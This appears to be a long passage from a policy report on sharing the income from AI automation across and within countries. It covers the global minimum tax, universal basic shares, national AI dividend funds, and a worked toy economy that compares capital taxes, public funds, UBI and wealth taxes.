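A minimum tax makes havens less attractive. The OECD's version, Pillar Two, sets a floor of 15% for multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a company earns $1 billion in profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring an exemption for a modest return on equipment and payroll, it owes another $100 million. The country where it earned the profit can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. A government that refuses to collect the tax may therefore just be giving the revenue to another government.

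The United States withdrew from the global minimum tax project in January 2025 because it objected to other countries taxing American profits. Congress then proposed extra taxes on payments to people and companies based in countries that did so, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*. The threat led to a compromise among 147 countries and jurisdictions, which the OECD announced on 5 January 2026 (*International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, 2025). Once countries put the deal into law, only the country where the profit arises will be able to collect a top-up tax from a group with an American parent.

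Many of the leading AI companies are American, so this is a large exception. A haven can tax them at 5% without another country using Pillar Two to collect the rest, although America's own tax on foreign profits may still apply. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* suggests that foreign companies may move their headquarters to the United States to get the same treatment. Milin and Georges still prefer the deal to abandoning the tax (*The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*). In September, the participating governments agreed on how to review one another's laws (Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework For Legislative* (2026)).

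The top-up tax still raises a lot of money in some places. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Next year's sum is about €900 per resident. But the money goes to the country where companies report their profits, which may have few of their customers or of the workers AI replaces.

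The Windfall Trust suggests building on both pillars by gradually raising the minimum rate for the largest and most profitable multinationals, perhaps to 25%, and letting customers' countries tax up to half of the profit above the threshold. Smaller firms would continue to pay ordinary national rates, so the system would become progressive. In the French example, the amount France could tax would double to $1.5 billion.

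The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that the higher minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year, or about $48 for each person in the world, though profits would be much larger after full automation. Companies might split up to stay below the threshold. The plan also needs the cooperation of the United States, which has just won an exemption from a lower rate. The Windfall Trust replies that this is a long-term plan and that crises can make radical ideas acceptable, as COVID did for direct payments to citizens.

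### Owning shares and controlling scarce inputs

A country can also draw income from capital located abroad, because shares pay dividends wherever a company moves. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) projects that, even without unusually fast automation, Chinese residents would own $1,046 trillion of assets in 2100, while the capital located in China would be worth only $714 trillion. The United States would be in the opposite position, with foreigners owning more than half of the capital there.

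A forced transfer of shares could still drive companies away before the law takes effect. A country that buys shares abroad also depends on the company's home government, which can tax dividends paid to foreigners or freeze their holdings. The American threat over the minimum tax shows how a government could use dividend taxes in a dispute.

Companies are also less free to leave if they need something that is scarce elsewhere. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. In principle, the governments involved could allow sales only to data centres in countries that apply an agreed tax. That would require far fewer governments to cooperate than a worldwide treaty, but buyers would try to smuggle chips or develop their own. The chip-making countries might also prefer to keep the money.

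Energy gives more countries some bargaining power. If a site with a quick power connection is worth $50 million a year more to a company than its next-best site, the government can charge the company up to that much before it leaves. That advantage disappears when another country offers equally cheap and reliable power.

### Why poor countries may stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers but little equipment, so imported machines and methods made those workers much more productive. Trammell draws on a 2021 argument by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that this process will end once capital can easily replace labour, because an additional machine will then produce about as much in a rich country as in a poor one. If one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000, and both grow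 20% a year, the first stays 20 times richer.

Countries would also lose the usual way to start becoming richer. Many did it by using cheap labour to make goods for richer customers. Some now hope to skip factories and export digital services instead, but AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* warns that AI that can work as a remote employee would probably undercut them.

Countries that own little AI could still get some income from natural resources. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But Trammell estimates that all natural resources together bring in only 5% of world income. That is $5.9 trillion a year, or about $1,100 per person if it all went to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. They would get much less in practice, because rich countries have oil and minerals too, and foreigners own some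 of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's. The 5% share could eventually rise if robots filled the world with factories and solar panels, but Trammell thinks this may take a long time.

Low wages also make automation less attractive. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year. Replacing a $65,000 worker in Seattle with the robot saves money, but replacing a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, Malawi, does not. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to $2,000.

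Coefficient Giving assumes that poor countries automate ten years later than rich ones. When rich economies grow 2% a year, a ten-year lag leaves a country 18% behind. If they grow 18% a year, the rate Coefficient Giving uses for a fully automated economy, they become about five times larger in ten years. Incomes in developing countries would then be about a fifth of what they would have been with no lag, although people there would still become much richer than they are now.

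Benzell and colleagues are more pessimistic, because in their simulations AI draws investment away from poor countries. US businesses adopt the technology immediately and borrow heavily to invest in it, which raises interest rates everywhere. China adopts it in 2042. India and sub-Saharan Africa don't adopt it this century but still pay the higher rates. The table compares their projections with and without transformative AI, in 2017 dollars.

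| Output | Without it | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2050 | $46.0 trillion | $87.5 trillion | +90% |
| World, 2050 | $321.7 trillion | $328.1 trillion | +2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 2050 | $10.0 trillion | $8.0 trillion | −20% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 2100 | $29.8 trillion | $23.0 trillion | −23% |

Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa falls from 5.9% of the American level in 2017 to 1.6% in 2100. It still rises in absolute terms, from about $3,500 to $9,300, but it would have reached $12,100 without transformative AI.

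These results depend on the strong assumptions that each region uses either the old technology or the new one across its whole economy, and that all regions produce the same single good. That rules out a clinic in Mali using a cheap AI doctor while nearby farms keep using the old technology. Capital's share of American income also stops at 60%, so the simulations don't cover full automation.

Coefficient Giving accepts that poor countries could catch up quickly if growth came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free, but it doubts this will happen because robots and data centres cost money even if their designs are free. It also accepts that poor countries could specialise in physical work if AI automated only office jobs.

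### Who would pay across borders

In November 2026, Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to India's government, proposed a "universal basic share" in Mint, which would give ordinary people everywhere part of the global economy's profits. He thinks a country that tried this alone could suffer devastating capital flight, so he wants an international agreement that multilateral organisations would carry out. He cites the World Trade Organization's trade rules and the International Labour Organization's conventions as precedents.

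Basu leaves the size of the share open. If it were 5% of all capital income, and capital received 40% of world output, everyone in the world would get about $284 a year, roughly what GiveDirectly's long-term payments provide in Kenya. If countries contributed in proportion to their GDP, the United States would pay in about $644 billion and Americans would get back $97 billion. The difference would be 1.7% of American GDP. The UN's target for foreign aid is only 0.7% of national income, and most rich countries miss it.

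National plans need less cooperation from other countries. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would give the public a share of the gains when its money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help companies create value. Power is the most obvious asset Britain has to offer. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied to connect to the grid, though some applications are probably speculative. Companies such as Microsoft have received connection dates as late as 2033, and a company might well give up some of its profit to start years earlier.

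Byrne's plan could work without a treaty, but it covers only companies that want something from Britain. If models running in Texas generate most of the profit from British customers, the fund won't capture it. The plan would also do nothing for Malawi unless Malawi had a comparable asset.

| Plan | Who pays | Who receives | Why the payer might agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic share | Owners of capital worldwide | Everyone | A treaty, or fear of unrest |
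| Windfall Trust's tax | The largest multinationals | Governments, including those of customers' countries | Access to customers |
| Byrne's fund | Companies that use British public assets | The British public | Faster access to power and other assets |
| A poor country's own fund | Its taxpayers | Its residents, later | They expect higher income later |

Company pledges can also send money abroad, but the donors choose who gets it.

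Poor countries could buy shares in foreign companies without anyone else's agreement, but they have little to invest. Average income in the countries that Coefficient Giving studied is $4,200. If a government there invested 2% of that every year at a return of 5%, it would have about $2,800 per person after 20 years, enough to pay each person $139 a year. Investing that money would leave $84 less per person each year for schools and clinics.

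Anything larger would have to come mostly from rich countries, and The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* finds little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones. A treaty would also have to persuade tax havens to join. If a haven with a million residents attracted $1 trillion of capital earning 10%, a 5% tax on that income would raise $5,000 per resident, far more than the $284 from the universal basic share. Rich countries would have to pay the haven more than it would lose by joining, or threaten its trade.

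Poor countries could bargain by withholding minerals, closing their markets to AI companies, or hosting the data centres that other governments want to tax. They would have more leverage if they acted together, as African governments are trying to do at the UN. They also have more leverage while foreign companies still need their workers.

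## Comparing the schemes on one set of numbers

The proposals so far differ in size as well as design, so this section compares them using the same invented economy of 100 people. Everyone earns the same wage. Ten people, the owners, hold 90% of the capital in equal parts, and the other 90 people share the remaining 10%. A "typical person" here means one of those 90.

### Before and after automation

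Before automation, total income is 100, made up of 30 in capital income and 70 in wages, or 0.70 per person. The owners collect 27 of the capital income, or 2.70 each, while everyone else shares the other 3, or about 0.03 each. A typical person therefore has about 0.73 and an owner has 3.40, 4.6 times as much.

Automation raises total income to 1,000 and capital's share to 90%. Wages now come to 100, or 1 each. The owners collect 810 in capital income, or 81 each, and the others share the remaining 90, or 1 each. A typical person now has 2, nearly three times as much as before, but an owner has 82, 41 times as much as a typical person.

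When there are only two groups and incomes are equal within each, the Gini coefficient is the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population. It rises from 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24 to 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72.

### The first year of each scheme

A 30% tax on capital income raises 270, which pays everyone 2.70. A typical person also keeps 1 in wages and 0.70 of capital income, for a total of 4.40. An owner also keeps 1 in wages and 56.70 of capital income, for a total of 60.40.

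A public fund that receives 30% of every holding also collects 270. If it pays everything out, incomes are the same as under the tax, but the owners' direct share of the capital drops from 90% to 63%.

Suppose that legislators set a payment of 0.20 before automation, when that was a fifth of average income, and never changed it. The payments cost 20 in total, which a 2.2% tax on capital income covers. A typical person has 1 + 0.98 + 0.20 = 2.18, and an owner has 1 + 79.20 + 0.20 = 80.40.

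Finally, suppose AI companies earn a fifth of all capital income, or 180, and give the public 5% of their shares. The stake brings in 9, or 0.09 per person. If people own AI companies in the same proportions as other capital, a typical person has 1 + 0.99 + 0.09 = 2.08 and an owner has 1 + 80.19 + 0.09 = 81.28.

| Scheme | Money paid out | Typical person's income | Owner's income | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
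| None | 0 | 2.00 | 82.00 | 41 times | 0.72 |
| 30% tax on capital income | 270 | 4.40 | 60.40 | 14 times | 0.50 |
| Fund with 30% of all capital | 270 | 4.40 | 60.40 | 14 times | 0.50 |
| Fixed payment of 0.20 | 20 | 2.18 | 80.40 | 37 times | 0.70 |
| 5% stake in AI companies | 9 | 2.08 | 81.28 | 39 times | 0.71 |

Most of the differences come from how much money each scheme moves. The 5% stake does little because it covers only 1% of capital income. Even if the public owned every AI company, it would receive 180, less than the 30% tax raises. Mint's *Safety net cue* suggests that AI leaders may have realized that giving people a stake could win their support. In this economy, the 5% stake would cost each owner less than 1% of her income.

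### Ten years later

The tax and the fund soon stop giving the same results. Suppose the capital is worth 4,500 and always earns 20%, nothing wears out, and wages stay at 1. Owners save three quarters of their income and everyone else spends all of theirs. The table shows the position after ten years, including a version of the fund that reinvests 70% of its income.

| Scheme | Payment per person | Typical person's income | Gap | Owners' direct share of capital | Fund's share |
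|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 166 times | 97% | 0% |
| 30% tax on capital income | 7.2 | 8.9 | 19 times | 96% | 0% |
| Fund that pays out everything | 2.7 | 4.4 | 56 times | 88% | 10% |
| Fund that reinvests 70% | 3.0 | 4.7 | 51 times | 69% | 29% |

The tax collects 30% of the income from new capital as well as old. The first fund owns only what it received at the start, so the owners' new capital soon becomes much larger than the fund. The second fund keeps almost its original share, but at first it can pay each person only 0.81 instead of 2.70. Growiec and colleagues write that universal basic capital keeps pace with the capital stock automatically. In this example it does so only if people leave most of their returns invested or keep receiving a share of what others build.

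The fund still gives citizens the extra control over capital that Trammell and Ho describe, and it is harder to evade than the tax. If owners hid a third of their capital income from the tax, the first-year payment would drop from 2.70 to 1.89, but the fund would still collect its usual dividends.

These results assume that a typical person saves nothing even when her income more than doubles, which exaggerates the concentration of ownership. The example also assumes that everyone has a job at the same wage, and it leaves out other public spending and land rents. Total output is held fixed in the first year, however high the tax.

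The comparison also takes the amount of automation as given. *The AI Layoff Trap*, a 2026 paper, models companies that automate too much because each ignores the spending that other companies lose when it replaces workers. In the model, neither a UBI nor a tax on capital income changes this incentive. Retraining workers or giving them shares corrects part of the problem, but only a tax on automation itself corrects all of it. So a scheme could share income well and still leave companies replacing more workers than is good for their combined profits.

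### Whether an equal payment reduces inequality by itself

Growiec and colleagues claim that a UBI alone is neutral for inequality, because adding the same sum to every income doesn't change how spread out incomes are. They conclude that only the way a government pays for it matters.

To test the claim, suppose everyone's 2.70 comes from outside the economy, so nobody pays any tax. An owner then has 84.70 and a typical person has 4.70. The difference between them is still 80, but the ratio falls from 41 to 18, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.72 to 0.57.

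Their own measure of inequality falls too. It is the variance of incomes after dividing each one by the average, and the average includes the payment. If the average was m and everyone receives T, the measure is multiplied by:

[m ÷ (m + T)]²

Here that is (10 ÷ 12.70)², or about 0.62, so inequality falls by 38%. The claim would be true of the variance of undivided incomes, but Growiec and colleagues chose the other measure so that growth alone would not raise measured inequality. They concede in a footnote that the Gini coefficient will be "slightly affected", but in this example it falls by a fifth.

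The payment lowers the ratio more than the tax does. If the government collected the 30% tax but paid none of it out, the ratio would fall only from 41 to 34. Financing still matters, since a real government has to raise the 270. If it taxed only wages, the tax would have to exceed the total wages everyone earned.

### The policy table of Growiec and colleagues

The error doesn't affect their main comparison, because every scheme in it either pays for a UBI with a tax or permit sales, or distributes capital directly. The table gives their long-run results. For these two kinds of inequality, the results are the same whether automation is partial or complete.

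| Policy | Inequality of what people own | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or compute, with UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Robot and compute permits, with UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land, with UBI | Unchanged | Lower, but less reliably |
| Consumption tax, with UBI | Unchanged | Lower, but less reliably |
| Tax on AI software or tokens, with UBI | Unchanged | Unchanged |

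The invented economy fits the second row. In their model of full automation, a capital tax at rate τ multiplies income inequality by (1 − τ)², which is 0.49 for a 30% tax. In the invented economy, the tax also multiplies this measure by 0.49, lowering it from 5.76 to 2.82.

The last row applies only once software's share of income has shrunk to almost nothing. Before then, they expect a token tax to reduce inequality more than a capital tax might, because fewer people own AI software than own capital in general.

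They also report that universal basic capital lowers capital's share of all income while automation is partial, which is the weakest result in the comparison. In their production function, capital's share falls only when capital becomes more plentiful relative to output, so the scheme would have to raise total saving. They give no reason to expect that, and people who receive dividends without saving might well save less.

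The table shows directions but not sizes, so a 1% tax and a 60% tax get the same entry. It also leaves out how a tax changes investment.

### A simulated economy with wealth taxes

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* does estimate sizes. It simulates 2,000 households over 600 periods while the share of tasks that machines do rises from 50% to about 95%. Some households consistently earn higher returns than others, which concentrates wealth. Wage earners who save and buy shares slow that process, and each period new households with little wealth replace 2% of the existing ones.

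| Policy | Gini coefficient for wealth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| Income tax with UBI | 0.58 |
| Progressive wealth tax | 0.17 |
| Flat wealth tax | 0.15 |

The UBI's small effect is consistent with the example, in which the capital tax cut the income gap by two thirds but left ownership just as concentrated. The wealth taxes have a surprisingly large effect, with even a 1% tax bringing the coefficient down to 0.19.

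One reason is that the simulation covers 600 years, since it runs for 600 periods and its interest and depreciation rates are yearly. A 1% yearly tax takes 26% of a fixed holding in 30 years, but 99.8% of it in 600. Households alive when the tax starts would see a much smaller change than the final figures suggest.

The state also takes part of the tax in shares, at the value in the companies' accounts. Share prices don't fall and nobody has to sell in a hurry, so the paper treats its figures as an upper limit on what a real tax would achieve. The state eventually owns most of the capital, but the household Gini doesn't count state holdings, so it can show very little inequality even when the government controls nearly everything.

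The result also depends on wages. A flat tax takes the same fraction from every fortune, so it equalises wealth only because old fortunes shrink while people with little wealth keep saving. If wages disappeared, those savings would have to come from a UBI or some other payment.

In the simulation, households avoid tax by sheltering some of their wealth, and they move about 2% of it abroad for each percentage point of tax. At a tax of 5%, about 7.6% of household wealth is offshore, but counting that wealth barely changes the coefficient. The 2% figure is based on how rich people respond to wealth taxes today, but owners of robots and chips might move their capital much faster.

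In the simulation, who owns the capital does not determine whether a government can pay its bills. Both state ownership and a citizens' fund lead to runaway debt when the government promises a UBI and relies on a 15% income tax to fund it. Governments that tax enough stay solvent and use their surpluses to build up public shareholdings.

A tax on residents' wealth can't reach foreign owners. In the version where foreigners own the AI and its rent takes an eighth of output, those foreigners come to own about 70% of the country's capital. If the ten owners in the invented economy lived abroad, a 30% tax on the capital income of the 90 residents would raise 27 and pay each resident 0.30, the same amount each had paid in tax, so each would still have 2. A 30% tax on all income from capital inside the country would pay each resident 3, leaving each with 4.70 after tax.

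### The DeepMind Institute's ratings

A scheme that does well on income can still do badly in other ways. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) rate eleven policies on four criteria: whether a policy gives people agency and democratic power, protects their welfare, would last across different economic scenarios, and is something a government could realistically carry out. Jacobs and Imas both work at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in how governments treat AI.

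The 30% tax and the fund provide the same income in the first year, so they protect welfare equally well then, but the fund does better on agency because the public owns something. The tax is more feasible because governments already tax profits, and it kept up with growth better in the ten-year example. The 5% stake would be the easiest to introduce if companies offered it, but it hardly helps anyone. A reader who fears that a later government will cut the payment would weigh agency heavily and might rank the schemes differently from someone worried about destitution next year.

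A DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies on work, welfare and tax. An automated multi-agent system evaluated them in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human work. The paper recommends starting with targeted industrial policy and a negative income tax, which gives people with low incomes a payment that shrinks as they earn more. It calls this a "least regret" strategy, one that should do reasonably well whichever scenario occurs. Automated scoring makes it practical to compare many policies, but the scores will be unreliable if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

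Like other means-tested benefits, a negative income tax can produce the same incomes as a UBI while moving less money. In the invented economy, the government could produce the same incomes as the 30% tax and 2.70 payment by giving each typical person 2.40 and charging each owner 21.60. This would move 216 instead of 270, but officials would have to know each person's income before paying them.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

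The simplest warning sign that a scheme is failing to share the gains is a payment that shrinks relative to the economy. The fixed payment of 0.20 drops from 20% of average income to 2% when automation arrives. The fund that pays out everything distributes 27% of all income at first, but less than 10% after ten years. A shrinking payment may be acceptable if the scheme is meant only to prevent destitution.

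Ownership can become more concentrated even when payments seem adequate. Under the 30% tax, the typical person's income doubles in ten years, yet the owners' share of capital rises from 90% to 96%. Officials would need to track who owns shares through trusts and foreign accounts, or they would mistake capital moved abroad for a fall in concentration. They should also compare several years so that a brief jump in share prices doesn't mislead them.

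Landlords may collect much of the money through higher rents. The tax and payment leave a typical person 2.40 better off, but if the rent on the same home rises from 0.60 to 1.80, half of that gain goes to her landlord. Rents might have risen anyway, so stronger evidence that the payment is responsible would be rents rising faster in places where many residents depend on it and builders can't add homes.

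Korinek and Lockwood warn that the tax base can also disappear. In the invented economy, a 30% tax on wages raises 21% of all income before automation and 3% afterwards. The base of a capital tax can shrink too, which would show up as a growing gap between capital income in the national accounts and what owners report to tax officials. A government can hide the shortfall for years by borrowing, so rising debt during a boom is also a warning.

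*Infinite Potential* draws on 26 crisis games that RAND, a research organisation, ran between April 2025 and May 2026, usually with 10 to 16 officials, executives and researchers. Players worried that income-tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending surged. The games show what informed people fear but don't measure how likely it is. RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses pass a threshold. Everyone keeps a job in the invented economy, so the spending would never start unless the law also set a threshold for tax revenue.
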